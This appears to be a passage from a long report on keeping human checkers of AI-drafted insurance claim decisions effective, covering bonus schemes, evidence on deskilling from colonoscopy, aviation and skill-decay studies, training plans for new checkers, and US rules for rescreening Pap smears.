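Managers may prefer to penalize checkers for missed errors instead of paying bonuses. In the simple model, a penalty of 600 units for each escaped error has the same effect as a reward of 600 for each correct decision, and costs the office almost nothing. Yin and colleagues rule out penalties by assuming that pay can't be negative. Most escaped errors also never come to light. If only one in ten does, the penalty would have to be 6,000 units, which would ruin most people.

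Fear of blame can even encourage checkers to approve the AI's work. A checker who approves an AI's mistake can share the blame with the AI, while one who overrules a correct draft takes all of it. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) studies a decision maker who wants to share blame in this way and finds that a less accurate AI can improve the result because the person relies on it less.

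*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, concludes that making the operators of an AI legally liable for its errors can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. The same test is useful inside an office. Naming a checker as the person responsible doesn't help customers if that person has two minutes per draft and falls behind each time they flag a problem.

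### A bonus for the claims office

The claims office could pay its checkers by the hour and add a bonus for each planted or real error they catch and explain correctly. If a unit in the model is worth one dollar, the session plan needs a bonus of about 22 dollars per catch. That comes to about 290 dollars a month for the whole team, less than 5% of the cost of their 108 hours of checking at 60 dollars an hour.

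Sharing the bonus equally among the five checkers would be friendlier but a much weaker incentive. Each checker would receive only a fifth of the money for their own catch, so in the simple model effort would fall from 0.6 to 0.12. Individual bonuses will depend partly on luck, since each checker sees only about four planted errors a month, but this is tolerable while the bonuses are small.

It also needs a limit on false alarms. Each checker reads about 160 drafts a month and, at a false alarm rate of 1%, wrongly flags one or two. The office could review the work of anyone who wrongly flags more than eight in a month, which would almost never happen by chance at that rate.

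Nobody knows what a unit of effort is worth to these five people, so 22 dollars is a starting point. The office could offer 10 dollars in some months and 30 in others, chosen at random and announced in advance, and compare the detection rates after about eight months, as in the session plan. Making drafts easier to check may be a better use of the money. If linked clauses and photographs halve the effort a check takes, the bonus needed for the same detection rate halves too.

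## Keeping the skill of experienced checkers

A bonus can make checkers look harder, but it can't restore knowledge they have lost. A former claims handler who now only reads AI drafts may remember that the policy has a flood exclusion but forget how it applies to a burst drain. The best-known evidence that working with AI can weaken experts' skills comes from medicine.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

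In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The AI ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

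In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and it occurred at all four centres.

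The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

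When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than they had found without it before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would also lower the rates both with and without AI. The rate without AI fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could partly be chance, since unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

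If the fall is real, it happened too quickly to look like forgetting. These doctors had decades of practice and still did nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues assume that relying on the AI left doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, the problem is attention or effort, which extra practice might not fix.

### Later studies of the same question

In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez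 (2026) also treats the result as an early signal from a weak study design.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and after it was removed their share was not significantly different from their starting level.

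Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. A modest loss in the Norwegian study is also possible, since its margin of error includes a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%. And the AI didn't help those doctors find more, so they may never have come to depend on it.

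*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI didn't decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that it covered one centre and no beginners, and that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

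In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that the Japanese doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* answers that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that doctors wouldn't need AI to see growths that large, so the patients probably differed. Whichever explanation is right, an overall detection rate can hold steady while people get worse at finding the most serious problems.

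These studies suggest that experts who keep doing the work are unlikely to lose their skill for good. They are less reassuring about the claims office, where the checkers no longer settle claims at all. A closer comparison is a group of accountants who had used automated software (without AI) for more than a decade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, which found that when the software was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

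### How fast unused skills fade

The standard estimate of how fast unused skills fade comes from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), in which Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results on people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. Within a day, people had lost almost no skill. After more than a year, their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which puts the average person below about 92% of people who have just finished training. But only about 2% of the results covered gaps that long, and half covered a week or less.

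*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Someone whose accuracy rose from 50% to 90% in training would be down to about 70% after 6.5 months. The analysis covers only skills that involve physical movement, so its figures can't be used to predict how quickly people lose a skill like reading insurance policies.

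Mental skills probably fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 analysis, the average loss was 1.15 standard deviations for mental tasks and 0.75 for physical tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pools 111 results relevant to workplaces, found the greatest loss in tasks with moderate mental demands and almost no physical demands, which describes claims work fairly well. It also found no steady relationship between how long people went without practice and how much skill they lost, so nobody can predict when a checker will have forgotten the exclusions.

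People generally lose the ability to recall something before they lose the ability to recognise it. A checker who could no longer list the conditions of the flood exclusion might still notice a wrong one in a draft. But if the draft leaves a condition out, the checker has to recall it to notice the omission. A multiple-choice test of policy knowledge tests recognition, so it would make a team look better prepared for omissions than it is.

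Most of these studies trained beginners and tested them later, and experts should do better. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of older studies, many of them military, cites a 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley, which concluded that the level people reach in training best predicts how much skill they keep. People also usually regained their old level with less than half the original practice. In a 1971 study of pilots whose skills had declined, commercial pilots needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to become proficient again.

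Claims checkers need regular practice even though relearning is quick, because they use the skill on every draft and nobody tells them which draft is wrong. A 1973 survey of US Army aviators, which Gawron also describes, suggested that excusing them from flying and retraining them later would produce better pilots for less money than the usual practice flights. That works when somebody knows in advance that a pilot is returning to the cockpit. For claims checkers, retraining on demand makes more sense if the office has to stop using the AI for storm claims and can give its staff a few days to prepare.

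Waiting until checkers say they feel rusty would also be unwise. In a 1973 study of private and commercial pilots, neither their opinions of their own skill nor their scores on written quizzes were related to how well they flew.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are the closest thing to a long-running experiment on experts who supervise a machine. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots mostly retained their ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument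 failures.

Pilots who reported more stray thoughts while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may need to stay actively engaged in supervising the automation to keep their mental skills. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had 16 pilots and no control over how they had spent their careers.

Hand-flying skill can also decline without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

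Older experiments also found that procedures fade before physical control. Gawron describes one from 1972 in which people practised flying a simulated space vehicle into orbit and dealing with emergencies. After one month without practice they were already much worse at the procedures, while their control of the vehicle got only moderately worse over the first three months. Settling a claim is almost entirely procedure and judgement, so the skills of the claims office's checkers will probably fade more like the procedures did.

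### Rules that keep people in practice

Several professions have recency rules, which require people to have done a task a set number of times within a set period to stay authorised. The table shows the main US rules for pilots, doctors who read mammograms (breast X-rays) and nuclear reactor operators.

| Who | Minimum | Period | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots carrying passengers | 3 take-offs and 3 landings | 90 days | Do the missing ones without passengers |
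| Pilots flying by instruments | 6 approaches, plus holding patterns and course tracking | 6 months | Make up the missing tasks, or pass a check after a longer lapse |
| Doctors reading mammograms | 960 examinations | 24 months | Read up to 240 under supervision |
| Reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | Each calendar quarter | Work 40 hours under supervision |

The 90-day passenger rule for pilots covers take-offs and landings because they leave little time to correct a mistake. The 90-day period fits the results of the 1972 spaceflight experiment quite well for vehicle control, but by that evidence a rule for procedures would need a much shorter period. The passenger rule therefore protects the part of the skill that seems to last longest, and a pilot can satisfy it without working out the aircraft's position unaided.

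US aviation guidance goes further than the recency rule but sets no minimum amount of manual flying. In a 2013 safety alert, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because manual handling errors had increased and constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) says the agency mandates minimum hours of manual flying, but the recency rule counts take-offs and landings, and the alert is only advice. Of the 118 lung specialists surveyed for the paper, 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI. Few of them had much AI at work yet, so their answers reflect what they expect to need.

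The mammography rule exists because a reader who sees few images may get worse at reading them. In *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States* (2011), Buist and colleagues found that radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms and caught a similar share of cancers. This is some evidence for reading more, but it doesn't show that 960 is the right minimum. England's screening programme expects each reader to see 5,000 mammograms a year, about ten times the American minimum.

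Even people who read many cases get little practice at finding rare problems. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, ordinary double reading found five cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a doctor who reads the American minimum of 960 mammograms in two years sees about five cancers in that time. Claims checkers get even less practice, since 960 drafts contain one error on average. A rule that set a minimum number of drafts to read would therefore give checkers practice mostly with correct drafts.

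The nuclear rule deals with this best. Reactor operators' shifts keep them familiar with the plant, but emergencies are so rare that the shifts can't teach them what to do when it fails. Operators must therefore also follow a requalification programme that lasts no more than two years, with an annual operating test, usually in a simulator, and a comprehensive written examination. The simulator lets them practise responding to failures they rarely see on shift. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of seven shifts a quarter with five or ten, so the requirement of seven looks like custom. Even so, combining routine work, rehearsed failures and a test of what people can do is a better model for the claims office than the other rules, which mainly count repetitions.

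### Doing the work and checking it

Claims checkers could practise either settling claims or checking drafts. Both require knowing the policy and reading the evidence, but someone settling a claim has to reach a decision without a draft, while a checker is given a plausible answer and has to resist simply accepting it.

Some evidence suggests that doing the work helps people find faults in it. Lenharo describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. The trial tested how people learn something new, so it provides little evidence about how experts keep the knowledge they already have.

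Being able to do the work isn't enough to catch errors in it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could write simple code themselves, but they still missed most of the silent defects in AI-written code. An experienced claims checker may know exactly how to handle a burst drain claim and still approve a draft letter that gets it wrong, because the letter reads well and the last 900 were right.

Gardlin and Sitterley concluded that people retain most from training on the task itself when that task is single and fixed, but that broader training works better when there is enough of it and the task is partly unpredictable. Checking for known faults, such as wrong limits, resembles the fixed task, so checkers should practise it on drafts with those faults. Settling whole claims is the broader training, and it should help more with faults nobody has listed. It also makes people recall what a complete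 decision contains, which they must do to notice an omission.

All this is inference. There seems to be no experiment showing that experienced checkers who regularly do the underlying task without AI catch more errors than colleagues who don't. The claims office is too small to run one. An insurer with 100 checkers could assign 50 of them at random to this practice and plant four errors a month in each of the 100 checkers' work. After six months, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about ten percentage points in the share of planted errors the two groups caught, even if individual checkers varied a good deal.

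### A practice plan for the claims office

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." The claims office has to act before one exists, so it should choose cheap measures that produce evidence about whether they work.

The session plan already gives each checker about 80 unaided judgements a month, recorded before the AI's draft appears. However, these judgements are short and don't include asking the customer for a missing photograph, calculating the exact payment or writing the letter.

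Each checker could settle four live claims a month from start to finish without seeing the AI's draft. If a claim takes 40 minutes, this would take the team about 13 hours a month and cost about 800 dollars at 60 dollars an hour. The office should choose the claims by kind, because if it picked them at random, each checker would get a kind that makes up one claim in 100 only about once in two years.

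When doctors practise without AI, their patients may lose its benefit. The claims office can avoid this problem by holding each letter until it has compared the checker's decision with the AI's. This comparison protects the customer, because the checker will almost certainly be wrong more often than an AI that errs once in 1,000 decisions. When the two disagree, a third person decides without knowing which decision came from the AI.

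The comparison also lets the office measure checkers' accuracy at almost no extra cost, by using the AI's answers as the standard. The team settles 240 claims a year this way, and the AI will be wrong on about one of them every four years. If checkers are wrong on one claim in 20, their mistakes will cause about 50 disagreements for each one caused by an AI mistake. If the share they get right fell from 90% to 80% from one year to the next, the office would have a nearly nine in ten chance of detecting the drop. Van de Sande and colleagues advise hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and the checkers' accuracy on these claims would be the office's figure for performance without AI.

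Most of these results will show that the AI was right, so the office should give them to checkers once a month, as it does with false alarms, and discuss them alongside real errors the AI has made.

The weekly warm-up on four closed claims can serve as the drill on past errors if checkers write down the right decision and the clause that supports it before they see each answer. *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014), an analysis of research on learning, found that tests strengthen memory more when people recall the answer than when they only recognise it.

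If half of the warm-up claims are wrong, each checker sees about nine errors a month, so each of the 12 kinds of error appears roughly every six weeks. If a checker misses one kind, it should appear again the following week, and then at longer intervals once they get it right. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) report that spreading practice over time often helps a great deal, though longer gaps didn't help in every study. No research gives the best interval for insurance exclusions, and the office can shorten it for any kind that people keep missing.

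Rotation gives checkers real responsibility as well as exercises. Gawron describes a 1967 comparison in which military pilots who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than pilots with flying duties. The problem was worse after two years or more. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to rely on drills alone. In the claims office, one checker at a time could spend a month on appeals and complaints, which somebody has to handle without AI anyway, so each checker's turn would come every five months. They would see how wrong decisions affect customers. They shouldn't handle appeals against decisions they passed themselves.

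The office also needs a recency rule of its own, mainly for people who return from long leave or have practised too little. A checker who has settled fewer than ten claims unaided in the past three months would settle six under a colleague's review before checking alone again. The rule is meant to restore skill, so no one should lose pay because of it.

| Part of the plan | What rests on evidence | What rests on custom or guesswork |
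|---|---|---|
| Four unaided claims a month | Unused skills fade, and mental ones probably faster | The number four, and whether settling claims makes people better at checking |
| Weekly drills on past errors | Recalling an answer strengthens memory more than recognising it | Four claims a week |
| Missed errors return sooner | Spaced practice often helps | One week, then longer |
| A month on appeals in every five | One old comparison of pilots | The length and timing of the turn |
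| Ten unaided claims in three months | Recent practice predicts how precisely pilots fly | The threshold, the period and the six supervised claims |

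## Training new checkers who have always had AI

Under the practice plan for experienced checkers, each of them settles four claims a month without AI. That may be enough for somebody who settled claims for ten years, because people relearn an old skill much faster than they first learned it. But a recruit who has never settled a claim would be learning the skill for the first time, with only 48 claims a year to practice on. A full-time handler who takes 40 minutes over each claim would settle that many in four days.

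El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, use "never-skilling" to mean never developing a skill in the first place. They are writing about young doctors, and they admit that there is little systematic evidence yet. Never-skilling is probably harder to notice than deskilling, because recruits have no earlier performance to compare with. An experienced checker, by contrast, may remember being quicker to spot a misread exclusion.

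### Why firms stop training beginners

Beginners used to offset part of the time spent training them by doing useful work. Suppose a beginner takes an hour over a simple claim and a colleague spends 15 minutes reviewing it. An experienced handler would have needed 40 minutes, so the lesson took 35 extra minutes of staff time. Now the AI drafts the same decision for almost nothing and a checker reads it in five minutes. The lesson still takes 75 minutes but saves only five, so the extra time has doubled to 70 minutes.

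The office may never recover what it spends on training, because a trained checker can leave for a competitor that paid nothing for it. Any one insurer can plan to hire people whom others have trained, but they can't all do so. An insurer that trains no one also saves money immediately, and doesn't face the shortage until its older staff retire.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build this problem into a model of the whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to verify it, which depends on experience. They call the loss of beginners' work the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simplest version, the stock of experience S changes at the rate

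$$\dot S = T_m + T_{sim} - dS$$

Here T<sub>m</sub> is the time people spend on routine work that AI can take over, T<sub>sim</sub> is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. In the long run, experience S settles at (T<sub>m</sub> + T<sub>sim</sub>)/d. The cost of verifying a task is proportional to 1/S, so it doubles if experience halves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experience fades at 10% a year and AI takes over 80% of the routine work, with no practice to replace it. The stock of experience eventually falls to a fifth of its old level, and verification costs five times as much. But after five years the stock is still at 69%, so a firm could go a long time without noticing how far it will fall.

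To keep S above a chosen floor S<sub>min</sub>, people need at least dS<sub>min</sub> − T<sub>m</sub> of simulated practice. Once at the floor, they need to replace each further hour of lost routine work with an hour of practice. In a fuller version of the model, unrealistic practice counts for less, and education multiplies practice instead of adding to it, so a course without any practice builds no experience.

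Most of this has been argued but not measured. Catalini and colleagues assume that routine human work shrinks as AI improves, and they don't measure people's ability to check. Catalini tells Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, that "the ladder is breaking", but the evidence is about hiring. The paper cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) puts the gap at 19%. In the earlier study, employment fell mainly where people use AI to replace work rather than to support their judgement. These findings fit the argument, but they don't show that young people who do get jobs are learning less.

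The equation also makes the strong assumption that time spent checking an AI's work adds nothing to experience. If people can learn a trade by working with an AI, the loss of junior work matters much less.

### Can people learn a job while AI does it?

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 high school mathematics students to practise without AI, with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the no-AI group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. On a later exam that all the students took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the no-AI group, while the tutor group's scores did not differ significantly from the no-AI group's.

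The guided tutor therefore seems to have prevented the harm, but Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that it produced no measurable benefit. A training manager who judged recruits by their assisted work would have thought both groups were doing very well.

Fan explains such results with an old distinction between performance, which is what people can do during practice, and learning, which is what they can still do later and in new conditions. Recalling a rule, noticing a mistake and correcting it make practice feel harder, but they often make the learning last. If an AI does these things instead, people may lose much of the learning that practice was meant to produce.

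The Anthropic trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the closest experiment to training at work. Programmers who had an AI assistant scored well below the 67% that the others averaged on a later quiz. The participants all knew Python, and more than half had programmed for at least seven years, but they were new to Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an assistant that could write the complete answer if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors in it and understanding the concepts. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it.

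Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How participants used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left the coding to it | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
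| Relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

This group had only 26 people, about four for each row, and they chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the lowest scores came from people who left the debugging to the AI, which is a bad sign for checking. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

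Other experiments have found both gains and losses. Fan reports that Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an assistant and found that it raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who asked for explanations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions. Fan notes that researchers have randomised which AI people get but not how they use it, so nobody has established that asking for explanations causes the better result.

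The largest gain Fan reports came from reversing the roles. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 participants practised empathic communication while the AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

Evidence from real jobs also suggests that beginners can keep what they learn with AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies during conversations. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the newer and less skilled ones gained most. When the AI was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement. The less experienced ones had also begun to communicate more like their best colleagues.

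This is some evidence that people learn from working with AI, but it comes from one firm, and the outages were not a randomised test. The finding is also hard to apply to checking. A support agent who sends a suggested reply sees within minutes whether it helped, while a claims checker who approves a draft usually hears nothing more about it. The outages also didn't test whether agents could recognise a bad suggestion, which is a checker's whole job. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors didn't clearly keep their gains once they no longer had the AI.

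### Will there be enough people to judge proofs?

Mathematics faces this problem now. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese press report, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Claude helped produce runs to about 17 million lines of code. A computer has checked every line, but people do not yet understand the proof. If today's graduate students stay in mathematics, they will do much of the work of understanding it.

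*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

That number doesn't measure how far the probability fell. A drop from 90% to 85% counts the same as a drop from 90% to 10%. The form spread through email lists and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, so the mood may be worse now.

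The question also didn't mention AI, and young scientists have other reasons to leave. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists shortly after the US government began cutting and freezing research grants in 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than six months earlier. In mathematics, though, AI is probably a large part of the explanation. When Brandenberger and colleagues asked how AI had affected motivation, more than three-quarters said AI had reduced it, according to DeepTech.

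Even a mass departure from universities wouldn't necessarily cause a shortage of people who can judge proofs. People who leave for companies may keep that ability, and some who stay may never learn it. Universities could also still fill every post if there are more good candidates than posts. The survey doesn't measure who can judge proofs or how many good candidates there are for each post.

The written answers are more useful here because they describe how the training might fail. One respondent's first paper grew out of simple but tedious calculations for an older student, who became a mentor. AI could now do those calculations, but the respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects. Another had started asking AI to explain difficult arguments and found it harder each time to work one out alone. Several professors gave a third respondent AI-generated proofs to check,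 and the respondent felt downgraded from a collaborator to a "machine checker". Others said that AI helped them understand papers faster or kept them from getting stuck. These individual accounts can't show how common such experiences are.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that society will still need mathematicians, partly to teach and to decide which questions matter. They want universities to judge people more by their talks, oral examinations and mentoring, instead of treating papers as decisive. Records of such examinations would also be a better measure of the supply of future checkers than a survey of intentions, because they would show how many new mathematicians can explain and defend a proof in person.

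### A training sequence for the claims office

The claims office can train a recruit in four steps. No experiment seems to have tested the whole sequence, and the amounts of practice are guesses.

1. Settle claims without AI to a set standard. The trainee settles 150 closed claims and then 50 more as a supervised test, and passes with at least 45 right. Someone who is right 80% of the time would pass about one time in 20, while someone who is right 95% of the time would nearly always pass. This step comes before any checking because a person who has never produced a complete decision will struggle to notice what a draft leaves out. An AI may comment on a finished attempt, but it shouldn't suggest the decision.
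2. Find known errors, with feedback. The trainee reads 240 drafts, half of them wrong, with ten examples of each of the office's 12 kinds of error. Finding faults in a convincing draft takes practice of its own. The live queue can't provide it, because even a checker who read 2,000 drafts a month would need five years to meet 120 errors. The feedback should name the fault and the clause. In a trial with 329 students that Fan describes, the odds that students revised their work were nearly three times as high after direct feedback as after questions that only asked them to reflect. The step ends with 100 drafts of which only five are wrong, so that the trainee doesn't go on expecting an error in every second one.
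3. Check live drafts under supervision for three months. The trainee reads about 160 drafts a month, and an experienced checker reads the same ones without seeing the trainee's verdicts. This protects customers while the trainee gets used to work in which almost everything is right, and learns when to ask for help. Real errors will be too rare to show whether the trainee is ready, so the office plants 24 over the three months. That is enough to reveal someone who catches hardly any, but not to measure the rate well. A trainee who catches 14 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 76%.
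4. Check alone, starting with small payments and adding refusals and large payments later. A trainee who knows that someone else will read every draft can leave the hard ones to that person, and the office can't pay for two readers forever. The cost of this step falls on customers. If a new checker reads a fifth of the refusals and catches 40% of the errors instead of 60%, about two more wrong refusals go out each year. From here on, the new checker follows the same practice plan and recency rule as everyone else.

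| Step | Trainee's extra hours | Experienced staff's hours | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling claims without AI | 200 | 50 | An hour a claim, and 15 minutes to review it |
| Finding known errors | 48 | 60, the first time only | Reading and feedback, and half an hour to write each error |
| Supervised checking | 13 | 53 | A second reading of every draft, and an hour's discussion a week |
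| Sole checking | 0 | 0 | Nothing beyond normal work |

Training the first checker takes 424 hours, which costs about 25,000 dollars at 60 dollars an hour. Each later one takes 364 hours, because the office can reuse most of the errors it has written. The session plan needs about 1,300 hours of checking a year. If checkers stay for five years on average, the office trains one a year, which adds 28% to those hours. If they stay for only one year, the office spends more time on training than on checking. It could reduce the cost by sharing closed claims and known errors with other insurers, with customers' details removed. Sharing would also make each firm less tempted to leave the training to others.

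Each trainee needs more than 100 hours from experienced colleagues, even when the errors used in training are already written. Training one checker takes about four and a half months, so replacing all five one after another would take nearly two years. The office has to start while the people who settled claims before AI are still there to review the work.

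## Putting the programme together and judging it

American laboratories that read Pap smears have long had to combine random checks, workload limits and tests of their screeners. The screeners examine cells from the cervix under a microscope, looking for cancer or changes that could lead to it. Most smears are normal, and a missed abnormal one may go unnoticed for years. Claims checkers are in a similar position, because errors are rare and a missed one may not come to light for a long time.

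### The rules for reading smears

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalls that some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), and the detailed rules took effect in 1992. National testing of individual screeners began only in 2005, according to the *Informational Supplement* (2006) from CMS, the federal agency that enforces the rules. Until then there were no qualified national testing organisations and too few slides with an agreed answer.

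Current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a second qualified person to re-read at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative before the laboratory reports them. The laboratory picks these cases at random but must include some patients with a higher risk of cancer. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or get through 100 in less than eight hours, which allows just under five minutes a slide. Laboratories may not use this limit as a target. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, based on that person's results, and reviews it at least every six months. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory re-reads any normal smears it still has from her previous five years.

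Every screener also takes a yearly test, which eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* sets out. The test has ten slides, a two-hour limit and a pass mark of 90%, and anyone who calls a high-grade slide normal fails automatically. Those who fail take a second test within 45 days. If they fail again, they get extra training, and someone else re-examines every slide they read until they pass a 20-slide test. After a third failure, they must stop reading smears until they have completed 35 hours of education and passed another 20-slide test.

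### How well the smear rules work

The second reading seems to be the weakest part. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that most US laboratories used it to calculate that their screeners caught well over 95% of abnormal smears. In large blinded studies, the figure was around 80%. The second readers missed most of the errors. In one trial they caught only 30% of the abnormal smears that the first reader had passed, and none of the more serious ones.

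Suppose a laboratory has 100 abnormal smears, of which the first readers catch 80. If second readers re-read all the other smears and find six of the 20 missed ones, the laboratory will calculate that the first readers caught 80 out of 86, or 93%. If the second readers find only two, the figure rises to 98%. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a federal advisory committee, Gill (2012) writes, "The worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be." He cites a laboratory that re-read 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners.

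This should worry the claims office, because its checkers, like the second reader, look at work that a competent first reader has already finished and expect to find it correct. The 60% detection rate in the example could easily be too high, and the office won't know unless it plants errors. The smear rules don't require planted errors among the slides for second reading.

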